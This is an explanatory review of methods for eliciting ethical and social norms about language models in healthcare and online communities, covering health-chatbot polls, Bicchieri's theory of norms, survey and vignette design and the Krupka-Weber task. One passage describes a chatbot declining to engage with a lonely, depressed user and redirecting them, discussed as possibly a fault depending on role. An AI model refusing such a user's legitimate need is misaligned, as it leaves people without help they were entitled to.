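# Eliciting ethical and social norms for language models in healthcare and social computing

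## What a norm is, where language models are being used, and why people are asked

Eliciting norms for language models means asking the people who use these systems, are responsible for them or are affected by their output what conduct they find acceptable, and what conduct they think others find acceptable. Most researchers use surveys and interviews. They have concentrated on hospitals, health services and online communities, where people began using the systems before anyone had agreed on rules for them. Unsettled questions include whether a doctor must say that software drafted a letter, and whether a member of a support forum may post advice that a machine wrote.

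A large language model (LLM) is a system that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers train it on a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to shape how it responds to requests. The same model can summarise a medical record, answer a lonely person or write a product review, depending on the prompt and the software around it. Its output is fluent even when it is wrong. Readers usually cannot tell from the wording whether a person or a model wrote a text, and this is the starting point for much of the argument about disclosure (telling people that an AI system wrote, summarised or influenced what they receive).

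### The uses at issue

The most visible use of LLMs in healthcare happens outside the clinic, when people type symptoms or test results into a chatbot. Inside the clinic, an LLM may draft a reply to a patient's message, which a doctor or nurse then edits and sends under their own name. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Its microphone raises a question of consent that a drafted reply does not. Decision support software suggests a diagnosis or compares treatments, but the clinician is supposed to make the decision.

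Social computing is the technology people use to interact with one another, such as forums, peer-support services and shared work tools, and the study of that technology. Members post LLM-written text, and moderators use models to sort or remove posts. In peer support, where people with a common difficulty help one another, a model may suggest wording to the helper or answer in the helper's place. Companion chatbots, which companies design for ongoing personal conversation, involve no other human, which makes it less obvious whose expectations should count.

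### How many people ask chatbots about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. The most common reason was speed, cited by 28% of all adults, followed by working out the cause of symptoms, at 25%. Low cost, information about treatments and learning more about a doctor's diagnosis were each cited by 22%, and lab results by 20%. Some 18% wanted information on something they were uncomfortable talking about, and 15% wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor.

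Other polls have found similar rates of AI use for health information. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives 32% for the past year, based on a survey of 1,343 adults in February and March. West Health (2026), which runs a research centre with the pollster Gallup, found one in four in the last months of 2025. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) put the share who had ever done so at 27% in October 2025, using a poll by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The pollsters asked different questions about different periods, so these figures don't show whether use is rising. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, is a better guide to growth. It reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and older and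 among first-time users.

In the Pew survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and 44% of adults under 30 did so, compared with 17% of those 65 and older. KFF found that poorer users more often turn to AI because they lack an alternative. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, compared with 19% of all users. Of those who asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a clinician, and neither did 58% of those who asked about mental health. A rule that assumes a doctor will check the answer later would not suit these users.

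### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

In ordinary speech, "norm" can mean what most people do, what formal rules require, or what someone privately thinks is right. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines the term more narrowly, using beliefs and preferences, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Her definition is convenient for researchers because they can ask people about both.

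Suppose a patient writes to her doctor about a blood test and gets a clear, friendly answer. She then learns that an LLM drafted it and the doctor checked it. She does not mind, but she believes that people expect doctors to mention this.

Call the rule *R*: say so when an AI system drafted the reply. The situation *S* is a doctor answering a patient's message with such a draft, and the population *P* is, say, the doctors and patients of one health service. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of people who meet two conditions:

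1. Contingency: the person knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of type *S*.
2. Conditional preference: the person prefers to conform to *R* in *S*, provided that
   - (a) they believe that enough of *P* conforms to *R* in *S* (the empirical expectation), and
   - (b) they believe that enough of *P* expects them to conform (the normative expectation). Some people need more than this, namely a belief that those others also want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

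Bicchieri uses the term conditional followers, *P*cf, for the people who meet both conditions. Conditional followers who think that (a) and (b) currently hold are followers, *P*f, and they prefer to act on the rule. So *P*f ⊆ *P*cf ⊆ *P*. The norm exists if *P*cf is large enough, and people follow it if *P*f is large enough. A norm can therefore exist even when hardly anybody acts on it. Bicchieri leaves the required sizes to be determined by observation, and individuals have different thresholds.

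The patient supplies only part of this. Her belief is a normative expectation about doctors. It doesn't show whether doctors actually mention AI drafts, and it can't establish the conditional preference, which has to be the doctor's because the doctor decides whether to mention the draft. Researchers who question only patients learn what patients think doctors should do. They still have to ask doctors whether they would mention AI drafts if they thought their colleagues didn't.

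Why that matters becomes clearer with a little game theory. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for mixed-motive situations, where interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. (Driving on the right is a convention instead, since nobody gains by driving on the left alone.) Disclosure plausibly qualifies. Suppose that patients trust a practice's messages more when its doctors are open about drafts, but that each doctor would sooner skip the explanation. For either of two doctors the possible outcomes then rank as in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a situation in which self-interest leaves both parties worse off. A norm reorders them along the lines that Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, sets out:

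| What happens | Doctor's ranking without a norm | Doctor's ranking with a norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both doctors mention the draft | Second | Best |
| Only the colleague mentions it | Best | Third |
| Neither mentions it | Third | Second |
| Only this doctor mentions it | Worst | Worst |

Without the norm, a doctor does better by staying silent, whatever the colleague does. With it, the doctor does best by doing the same as the colleague, so there are two stable outcomes: everybody mentions the draft or nobody does. Which one the practice reaches depends on what each doctor believes about the other, so a doctor can sincerely agree that disclosure is right and still say nothing.

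For LLMs, the empirical expectation is probably the weakest part of a norm. Bicchieri says people form this expectation by watching what others do over a long time, but AI-drafted replies are still new. An undisclosed draft also looks like any other message, so patients cannot observe the practice directly. Bicchieri describes a similar problem with norms about private behaviour, where people judge conformity by its visible consequences and may judge wrongly. A patient who has never seen a notice about AI could conclude that her doctors do not use it, or that they use it and hide it.

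### Attitudes, preferences, principles and laws

An attitude is a person's own favourable or unfavourable view of something, as when the patient does not mind. Opinion polls on medical AI mostly measure attitudes. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. A hospital can learn from these results how people feel, but not what they think other patients or doctors expect of it.

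Attitudes are also a poor guide to behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) reviews field experiments in which people's behaviour diverged from their stated attitudes. It cites Warner and DeFleur's 1969 work on discrimination, in which people's actions were influenced mainly by what they believed society says one should do. Polls on chatbots provide a small example of the same divergence. KFF found that 41% of those who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and 65% of those who had done so said they were concerned about its privacy.

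Members of a group can be wrong about what the others think. Bicchieri recounts a study from Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people think their private views are unusual but most others share them. Patients at the practice could be making the same mistake. If none of them minds an undisclosed draft, but each supposes that the others do, the expectation of disclosure may survive although nobody personally wants it. A researcher would find this out only by asking patients both what they think and what they believe the others think.

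The patient's own opinion of what doctors ought to do is separate from these beliefs. The encyclopedia calls it a personal normative belief and notes that often only beliefs about what other people think ought to be done affect behaviour. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults say it is extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about AI use, a figure that measures what people want for themselves.

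A preference ranks options. The patient may prefer an AI-drafted answer today to an unaided one on Friday, and she would still prefer it whatever anyone else chose. Bicchieri's example is brushing her teeth, which she does whether or not she expects others to. A norm follower also has a preference, but it lasts only as long as the expectations behind it. We can test for a norm by asking whether the doctor would still mention the draft after learning that no colleague did, or that no patient expected it.

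If the doctor answers yes, and would disclose even in a practice where everyone else kept silent, then the doctor is not following a social norm but most likely an ethical principle about honesty. People hold such principles unconditionally, or at least aspire to. Bicchieri illustrates the difference by comparing excuses. Other people's behaviour is a tolerable excuse for not paying one's dues, but not for killing prisoners. She grants that philosophers can dispute how sharp the line is between social norms and ethical principles. Honesty towards patients seems to be close to that line, since one doctor may be honest on principle and another because colleagues are.

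Laws differ from norms in where they come from and who enforces them. A legislature specifies whom a law binds and the penalty for breaking it. Social norms grow out of repeated dealings, usually with no starting date, and people enforce them through gossip, blame or loss of reputation. If a state required disclosure, the doctor would have to mention the draft even if every patient found the notice tiresome. By contrast, Bicchieri describes a society where bribery is common because people tolerate it, even though the law forbids it and many individuals condemn it.

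### What surveys and interviews each contribute

A survey puts the same questions to many people. With a properly drawn sample, it lets researchers describe a whole population within a known margin of error (plus or minus 3 percentage points for KFF's full sample) and compare groups, such as the young with the old or the insured with the uninsured. But respondents can answer only the questions that somebody thought to ask. A Likert item, for example, is a statement that people rate on an ordered scale, such as "I am comfortable with AI-drafted replies". The patient can tick "agree" without being asked what she believes people expect of doctors.

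In an interview, people answer in their own words and the interviewer can follow up. PBS reports that roughly two in ten of those who used AI for health information had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider in the past. That percentage doesn't show what happened in those appointments or what these people would now want from a doctor who uses AI, but an interviewer can ask. Interviews also suit the study of norms because people follow most norms without reflection, and Bicchieri argues that the underlying beliefs surface only when something challenges them. Her example is a habitually truthful man who has to say whether he would stay truthful among systematic liars, which he has probably never considered. Answering reveals a condition on his truthfulness that he did not know he had, though an answer he makes up on the spot may not match what he would do. Twenty interviews, however detailed,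 also cannot show how common a view is.

In a mixed-method study, researchers collect both numerical and verbal data and use each to interpret the other. They may interview people first, to learn which rules they have in mind and what words they use for them, and then survey a larger group to count how many people hold each rule. Or they may survey first and then use interviews to understand an odd result.

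### Why ask, and what asking cannot settle

A hospital's lawyers could write a rule without asking the people it affects, but they would be guessing about matters those people know better. A norm belongs to a particular population and a type of situation, and outsiders easily misjudge where one type ends and another begins. A software supplier would class both an AI-drafted appointment reminder and an AI-drafted letter about a tumour as "patient communication", but patients may apply different norms to them. Members of a bereavement forum may distinguish between using AI to correct someone's grammar and using it to compose their condolences, a distinction that no general policy mentions.

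*Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) distinguishes norms that governments impose, norms that institutions such as journals and universities promote, and norms that emerge as people adjust to one another. Institutions tend to copy whichever of their peers moved first or has the most prestige. Norms that emerge spontaneously are no safer. In models and laboratory experiments, several alternatives compete, possibly for a long time, until one suddenly wins, and the winner need not be the best. Baronchelli's example is the informal rule that scientists should declare ChatGPT's help in editing a paper, which could burden non-native English speakers. Baronchelli concludes that open societies should base their formal decisions on inclusive and transparent public debate. The timing seen in laboratory games may not carry over to hospitals, but the argument favours asking people early, before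 one practice has become what everybody expects.

A more practical reason to ask people is that they may avoid or work around a system whose terms they reject. In the NORC poll, about half of adults said clear sourcing would raise their confidence in AI health information, four in ten said strong privacy protections would, and a third said nothing would. These answers are people's predictions about themselves and call for some caution, since some KFF respondents worried about privacy but uploaded their records anyway.

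An obvious objection to eliciting norms is that opinion does not settle what is right. Bicchieri warns of an ingrained tendency to slide from what is to what ought to be, and her examples of social norms include honour killing, which communities enforce by giving status to those who comply and ridiculing those who refuse. A researcher can therefore prove that a norm exists without showing anything in its favour. Even if every patient in the practice stopped expecting doctors to mention AI drafts, the doctor might still owe this patient a mention, because the patient cannot weigh the advice properly without knowing where it came from.

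## Writing survey questions that measure norms

A study of norms usually starts from a broad concern, such as whether people trust AI in healthcare. The researcher has to turn that concern into a question a stranger can answer in a few seconds, and its meaning is easily lost. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked British and American respondents how much they trusted LLMs to make accurate decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 meant no trust at all and a 5 meant full trust, but 2, 3 and 4 meant trusting LLMs less than humans, as much as humans, and more than humans. In the British sample, 54% picked "less than humans". That answer fits both someone who thinks doctors are nearly always right and chatbots usually are, and someone who has little faith in either. This was only a background question, but the ambiguity means a hospital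 could not act on the result.

The patient whose doctor sends her an AI-drafted reply about a blood test may trust that the answer is correct, that the practice keeps her record private, or that her doctor would tell her that AI drafted the reply. A survey needs a separate question for each kind of trust. Only the last is close to a norm, because it concerns conduct that people might expect of doctors.

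Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) list six features of a norm in *Cultural Compass*. They designed the list for testing whether LLMs break cultural norms in conversation, but it also works as a checklist for survey writers. The features are the culture; the situation; whether the norm holds between humans or between a human and an AI system; the kind of conduct (behaviour, belief or language); whether the wording describes a practice or prescribes one; and whether law or informal pressure makes people comply. "Do you trust AI in healthcare?" specifies almost none of these. A more specific question is: "Your doctor sends you a message about a test result. An AI system drafted it and the doctor checked it. Should the doctor tell you about the draft?" This wording specifies the situation, the people and the conduct, and "should" makes it prescriptive. Replacing "should the doctor" with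 "do doctors usually" would make it about practice. The question still leaves open whether the law requires disclosure. A respondent who believes it does may say yes for that reason alone, so the researcher may want to add that no law applies.

### Starting from topics, roles or information flows

Many questionnaires start from a list of ethical topics, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, and ask a few questions about each. The list helps avoid leaving out something important and makes the results easy to compare with published guidelines. But hardly anyone is against fairness, so questions this general produce high figures, as Pew's question about disclosure did, and a hospital still can't tell from the answers whether an appointment reminder needs a notice.

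Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, object that a principle like privacy means one thing between friends and another between employer and employee. They would start from the social role that the AI system occupies. For this they use the relational norms model, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, adapt from research on relationships between humans. According to the model, people expect each type of relationship to serve, or not to serve, four functions:

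- Care: meeting the other person's needs without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- Transaction: exchanging benefits and keeping track of them, so that each side gets a fair return.
- Hierarchy: coordinating people when one has legitimate authority over the other.
- Mating: finding and keeping a sexual partner.

In the earlier research, Americans expected siblings to show a lot of care and little transaction or hierarchy, and they strongly rejected mating. Earp and colleagues illustrate why such differences between relationships matter for AI with a user who tells a chatbot they feel lonely and depressed. The chatbot declines to discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This reply looks like a fault if the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it could seem like a sensible limit in a maths tutor. A survey that asked only how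 "AI" should respond to distress would mix the two judgements.

Reinecke and colleagues suggest turning the model into questions by keeping the role constant and changing who fills it. Respondents would rate how important it is for a human teacher, and for an AI teacher, "to offer support and encouragement" to a student. Other questions would cover the remaining functions and how the student should treat the teacher. The paper is a proposal and contains no data, but the earlier research on humans included the doctor-patient relationship, so health researchers could compare their results with those findings.

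A question about a role presupposes that people have expectations for it, and they may have none for AI companions. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes users who were unsure whether loyalty and exclusivity could apply to a partner that isn't human. Such users will probably still choose one of the answers on a survey. It would be safer to ask first whether they think any rule applies.

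In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum starts from the movement of information. On this theory, which Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, privacy does not mean secrecy, since patients tell doctors intimate facts all the time. People object when information flows in a way that breaks the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Five parameters describe a flow, and changing one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Suppose that an ambient scribe sends recordings of consultations to a software company:

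| Parameter | The flow as it stands | A change that might alter the judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The patient | A relative whom the patient mentions |
| Sender | The practice | The patient, using her own phone |
| Recipient | The company that runs the scribe | An insurer |
| Type of information | A recording of the consultation | The finished note, without the audio |
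| Transmission principle (the terms of the flow) | The patient agreed, for the purpose of writing the note | The company may also train its models on the recording |

Respondents can judge each changed flow separately. The people in KFF's poll who uploaded information and were worried may have done this too. Perhaps they accept a chatbot reading their test results but fear that its owner will sell the results.

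Contextual integrity is less useful when the objection does not concern information about a person, as when a member of a bereavement forum posts condolences that a machine wrote. Roles are a better starting point there, but survey writers who start from roles can easily forget the company behind the chatbot, even though Earp and colleagues stress that an AI system mediates between the user and its provider. For most surveys, it seems sensible to write the questions from roles and flows, then check the topic list for gaps.

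### Likert items and questions about other people

Likert items are quick to answer and easy to compare between groups. But even an item such as "Doctors should tell patients when AI drafted a reply" measures only the respondent's own opinion. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Averaging the scores treats the step from "disagree" to "neutral" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and nobody has shown that this holds for the people answering.

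To find out whether there is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, the researcher has to ask about other people as well. A doctor at the practice could answer three questions:

1. Ought a doctor to mention that AI drafted a reply?
2. Out of ten doctors here, how many do mention it?
3. Out of ten doctors here, how many think that a doctor ought to mention it?

The second answer is an empirical expectation and the third is a normative one. If eight in ten doctors answer yes to the first question but estimate that only three in ten colleagues would, the practice shows pluralistic ignorance. The questions specify "doctors here" because respondents asked about "most people" would each imagine a different group.

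These answers are guesses about behaviour, and they can be badly wrong. In *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of knowledge workers, some participants had assumed that other people simply used AI as a tool and were surprised to see their peers treat it almost as a friend. One participant's own chat log contained praise such as "Excellent work!". Researchers who want to know what people do therefore need logs or observation, but the mistaken guesses are still worth collecting because people act on them.

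The three questions don't measure the doctor's conditional preference, meaning whether the doctor would stop mentioning drafts if colleagues stopped. Asking this directly requires doctors to predict their own behavior, but a vignette can approach it indirectly.

### Vignettes and discrete choice experiments

A vignette is a short description of a situation that respondents judge, and the researcher varies its details. Suppose the AI-drafted message is either an appointment reminder or a letter about a tumour, the doctor has either read it closely or skimmed it, and the patient either gets a notice about AI or doesn't. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. If the researcher assigns the versions at random, a difference in the average ratings shows how much a detail matters. To test for a conditional preference, the researcher can tell half of a group of doctors that nearly all their colleagues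 mention AI drafts and the other half that hardly any do, then ask what they would do themselves. If the two halves answer differently, some of the doctors are probably conditional followers.

Reinecke and colleagues would use vignettes to check one group's ratings of roles against a second group's judgements. The second group might judge an AI companion that teases a sad user, or one that offers encouragement. If the first group had said that companions should provide care, the second group should judge the teasing to be wrong. Research on humans gives some reason to expect this to work. Earp and colleagues report that relational norms predicted Americans' moral judgements better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did.

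Three values for each of Nissenbaum's five parameters would make 3⁵ = 243 versions, so each respondent can see only a handful, and some combinations will be absurd. People who read several versions in a row also notice what has changed and may give it more weight than they would in a waiting room. A vignette about an undisclosed draft has to tell the respondent about the draft, so it measures how people judge the practice once they have found out, while the patient in the story doesn't know about it and might be content.

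In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between packages of features. A patient might choose between a reply in four days that the doctor has read in full and a reply tomorrow that the doctor has skimmed, and then work through more pairs with other mixtures. The researcher assumes that each package has a value *V*, which is the sum of the values of its features, and that people usually, though not always, choose the package with the higher value. In a common model, the probability of choosing A over B is

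P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

Suppose each day of waiting lowers *V* by 0.3 and a full reading by the doctor raises it by 0.9. A full reading is then worth three days of waiting (0.9 / 0.3 = 3). If reply A takes two days and includes a full reading, V_A = −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3. If reply B takes one day and has no full reading, V_B = −0.3. The model predicts that about 65% of patients will choose A.

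Ratings rarely reveal such trade-offs, since respondents can rate both speed and careful reading as very important. But a choice experiment measures preferences and doesn't require respondents to consider what others expect. It can also misrepresent people who hold a principle. A patient who thinks that doctors owe her disclosure still has to pick one of the packages, and the statistical model will estimate her principle's value in days of waiting. Researchers can at least count the respondents who chose the package with disclosure every time, even when the rest of the package was worse.

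### Rating a hundred uses of AI

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 uses and treatments of AI in one survey, from hospital triage to being rude to a voice assistant. The 589 American respondents matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each received 12 random items, either all from personal life or all from organisations, and went through them three times. They first reported their experience with each item. Then they ticked which of five moral qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. Finally, they rated its acceptability from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

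The table gives the mean acceptability of some health and social uses, with the percentage of respondents who ticked each quality.

| Use | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring one's health and booking appointments | 4.94 | 49% | 72% | 1% | 17% | 23% |
| Answering social invitations and messages automatically | 4.43 | 21% | 56% | 29% | 24% | 31% |
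| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 4% | 58% | 20% |
| Triage in an emergency department | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 11% | 38% | 46% |
| Making a dating profile look more attractive or successful | 3.23 | 19% | 48% | 84% | 35% | 35% |
| An AI psychologist as the main mental health support | 3.14 | 81% | 35% | 4% | 42% | 31% |
| Medical advice without a human professional | 2.98 | 88% | 23% | 2% | 23% | 27% |
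| A romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% | 12% |

The dating profile and the AI psychologist get nearly the same score for different reasons. Better safety testing might make the psychologist more acceptable, but it would not make the profile more acceptable.

Eriksson and colleagues then tested whether the five qualities could predict acceptability. They left out one use, fitted a regression to the other 99, predicted the missing score, and repeated this for every use. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in the mean scores. With risk and benefit alone, the figure fell to 69.6%, so including dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability improved the predictions.

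The 91.4% figure is based on averages, which remove most of the disagreement between people. It shows that the five qualities can predict which uses the public accepts more than others, but not that they explain 91.4% of what a person thinks. People who dislike a use may also simply tick everything bad about it. To check for this, the researchers averaged the perceptions of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, giving both groups equal weight. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variance, which is still a large share but slightly below the 50% threshold that the researchers had set in advance for their main test.

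The survey measures attitudes, since respondents rated how acceptable they themselves found each use. In an item about experience, they also rated whether most people or organisations in their country do the thing in question. This item comes closest to measuring a social norm, but it measures only an empirical expectation, because respondents were not asked what other people would approve of. On average about 70 people rated each use, so small differences between neighbouring scores mean little.

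### The Krupka-Weber task

In a direct question about other people's views, respondents gain nothing by thinking hard, and they may prefer an answer that makes them look good. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, devised a task that pays people for judging the shared view correctly. It works as follows:

1. The researcher describes a situation and lists the actions open to the person in it.
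2. Respondents rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate.
3. Before they start, they learn that the researcher will draw one action at random, and that everyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating will earn a bonus. In the original study this was $5 or $10.
4. The researcher codes the answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, which are evenly spaced, and takes the average for each action.

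The bonus turns the survey into a coordination game, in which respondents do best by giving the same answer as everyone else. They cannot confer, so they need an answer that stands out to all of them, and a shared norm provides one. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral category because it would have stood out for reasons unrelated to the norm. They also used only four categories because they feared that more would make it too hard for respondents to match on the norm.

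Here is an invented example. A hundred people rate a doctor who sends an AI-drafted reply without saying so. Twenty choose very inappropriate, 35 somewhat inappropriate, 30 somewhat appropriate and 15 very appropriate. The mean is

(20 × −1 + 35 × −1/3 + 30 × 1/3 + 15 × 1) / 100 ≈ −0.07

The modal (most common) answer is "somewhat inappropriate", and the 35 people who gave it would earn the bonus. A hospital would be overstating this result if it announced that silence about AI violates a norm, because the mean is close to zero and 45 people chose one of the "appropriate" answers. In the original study, by contrast, the most common answer almost always attracted more than half of the respondents. A researcher should report all four percentages, because a population split evenly between the two extremes would also have a mean near zero.

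Krupka and Weber tried the task with 199 people recruited through three American universities. The situations came from the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide money with another. In one version, the decider started with $10 and could give some away. In the other, both players started with $5, and the decider could give or take. The decider could end up with $8 and the other player with $2 in both versions, by giving $2 in the first or taking $3 in the second. Respondents rated giving the $2 at −0.44 and taking the $3 at −0.67, so people judge the act as well as the outcome. Researchers who study AI should therefore expect "did not mention the draft" and "concealed the draft" to get different scores even if the patient reads the same message.

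The scores also helped to predict what a separate group of players did with real money. For this Krupka and Weber used a choice model in which a player's utility from an action *a* is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the player receives, V is the value the player puts on that money, N(a) is the appropriateness score, and γ is how much the player cares about appropriateness. Across several experiments, players were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than inappropriate.

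The Krupka-Weber task is clever, but it confuses people. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated it with 751 Americans, giving some of them simpler instructions in place of the task's own. About half of those doing the Krupka-Weber task at first misunderstood how to answer. Its instructions ask for the respondent's own view of what is socially appropriate, while the bonus rewards guessing the most common answer. Paying the bonus made no significant difference to the ratings. Respondents still rated giving as more appropriate than taking, as in the original study, but the gap was nearly twice as large among people who rated appropriateness without trying to match anyone. Their ratings also best predicted how the original players had behaved, by a small margin.

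Dropping the bonus and asking directly saves money, but Huffman and colleagues advise caution, because most people probably agree about taking money from a stranger, so their own views and their guesses about others' views are much the same. Where norms are contested, direct ratings may instead reflect personal opinion or whatever sounds respectable. Norms about AI-drafted messages from doctors are surely contested, so a safer design is the two-stage method that Bicchieri and Xiao introduced in 2009. One group gives its own ratings, and another guesses the first group's most common answer. A bonus for correct guesses causes less confusion in this design because the answer is fixed.

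Having a stake in the situation may affect respondents' ratings less than one would expect. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings of the dictator game separately from givers, receivers and uninvolved people, and found that the norms were stable across the three groups. This may not hold in healthcare, because anyone can imagine being on either side of a division of money, but few patients have had to answer forty messages in a morning.

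### What two economic games show about LLMs

Niszczota and Antoniou used the Krupka-Weber task to test whether people apply the same norms to an LLM acting for someone as to a person acting alone. After excluding inattentive respondents, they had 2,658 people, 1,153 in the UK and 1,505 in the US.

The British respondents rated all eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in the dictator game. For half of them the decider was a person, and for the others it was an LLM to which a person had delegated the task. Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But ratings were lower for the LLM than for the person on eight of the eleven divisions, including every one that left the other player with less than half. The largest difference, for giving away £4, was 0.21, which is modest on a scale where neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart.

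The American respondents judged the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it, with neither getting anything after a rejection. They found it about as appropriate for an LLM to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They found it no more appropriate to reject a mean offer from an LLM than one from a person, but more appropriate to reject a generous offer if it came from an LLM, by 0.12 to 0.17. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike seeing a machine give away the money of the person it works for.

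The wording of the British experiment may account for part of its result. In the human version, "Participant A" keeps whatever is left. In the LLM version, the LLM receives the £10 and keeps the rest, and the instructions don't make clear that the money goes to the person behind it. Respondents may have wondered what a language model would do with the money. Nearly twice as many people gave the highest rating to handing over the whole £10 when the decider was an LLM as when it was a human, which fits this explanation.

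People can apply different norms to the same act depending on whether a human or an LLM performs it, and the difference depends on the role, so a hospital should not assume that patients who object to an LLM in one job will object to it in every job. The games don't show which jobs patients would object to. They involve anonymous strangers who meet once and divide a small sum, whereas a doctor has expertise that the patient lacks, a duty of care, and often years of acquaintance. In the terms of the relational norms model, the games are mostly about transaction and a consultation is mostly about care. Niszczota and Antoniou warn that results from economic games may not carry over to real life, and note that they studied only two rich Western countries. Ratings of appropriateness also don't establish what people will do. Niszczota and Antoniou note that Borthakur and colleagues, who observed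 behaviour in 2025, found people less likely to reject generous offers from an AI system than from a human.

### Wording faults and how a pilot exposes them

A pilot is a trial run with a few people like the intended respondents. Some can answer aloud and explain how they understood each question. The others complete the survey as usual, and the researcher looks for questions that people skip, that they answer inconsistently, or that nearly everyone answers the same way. Eriksson and colleagues first tested 88 uses of AI and 12 possible moral qualities on 120 Americans, and kept the five qualities that best predicted acceptability. Before the main study, they also dropped descriptions that were too vague, such as using AI to address environmental challenges.

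Some of their final items still contain two questions. One item is about AI that monitors a person's health and automatically books medical appointments. Someone who likes the monitoring but wants to make her own appointments has no good answer, and the mean of 4.94 doesn't show how many people held that view. Another item is about relying on AI for medical advice without a human professional. Its low score could reflect dislike of the advice or of the lack of a professional, and a hospital would set different rules depending on which it was. People who think aloud tend to expose this fault quickly, by saying "well, the first part, yes". Splitting the item fixes the problem, as does varying the two parts separately in a vignette.

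Niszczota and Antoniou found a similar fault only in the main study. To check attention, they asked respondents who "Participant A (the decision-maker)" had been. In the LLM version, Participant A was a person but the LLM made the decision, so both answers were defensible. Many respondents failed the check. The researchers stopped using it to exclude people and reported that this did not change their conclusions.

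Researchers include reversed items, which are statements worded in the opposite direction from the rest, to catch people who agree with everything. A questionnaire might contain both "Doctors should tell patients about AI drafts" and "Doctors do not need to tell patients about AI drafts". A respondent who agrees with both may not be reading the items, or may have missed the "not". These two cases look the same in the data, but researchers can ask respondents about their answers in a pilot. If careful readers miss the "not", researchers can reword the item without a negative, for example as "It is fine for a doctor to keep quiet about an AI draft".

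Examples can lead people towards approval ("AI tools, such as those that detect cancer early") or disapproval ("AI tools, such as chatbots that invent medical references"). Krupka and Weber avoided the problem by explaining their rating scale with an unrelated story about someone who finds a wallet in a coffee shop. If the example has to come from medicine, the researcher can give half of the pilot group a different one and check whether the two halves answer later questions differently.

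People who choose a neutral option may have weighed the matter and come down in the middle, may think that it depends, or may have no idea what the question is about. The last reason is likely to be common in questions about AI. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, the average experience with AI triage in emergency departments was 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its acceptability was 3.75, close to the neutral point of 4. Some of those ratings may be considered judgements, while others may come from people who didn't know enough to judge. Removing the middle option, as in the Krupka-Weber task, forces people who know nothing about the subject to take a side. It is usually better to add a separate "I don't know enough to say" option, and to ask everyone who chose the middle in the pilot why they did.

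## Running interviews, group discussions and diary studies

Someone who ticks "neutral" in a pilot survey can say why, and the reason is often more useful than the answer itself. Interviews, group discussions and diaries collect such reasons systematically. Each participant takes hours of the researcher's time, so a study usually has a few dozen participants, although AI interviewers are starting to change that.

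### Guides, cases and probes

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same main questions, listed in an interview guide, and adapts the follow-up questions, or probes, to the answers. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) used a typical guide to study how university students ask for help. It began with a yes/no question to check that the student had been in the relevant situation, followed by six open questions that moved from what happened, to how it felt, to general reflections. This order suits research on norms. A patient who begins with her opinion of AI may spend the hour defending it. Asking first about the last message she got from her doctor gives her something to test that opinion against.

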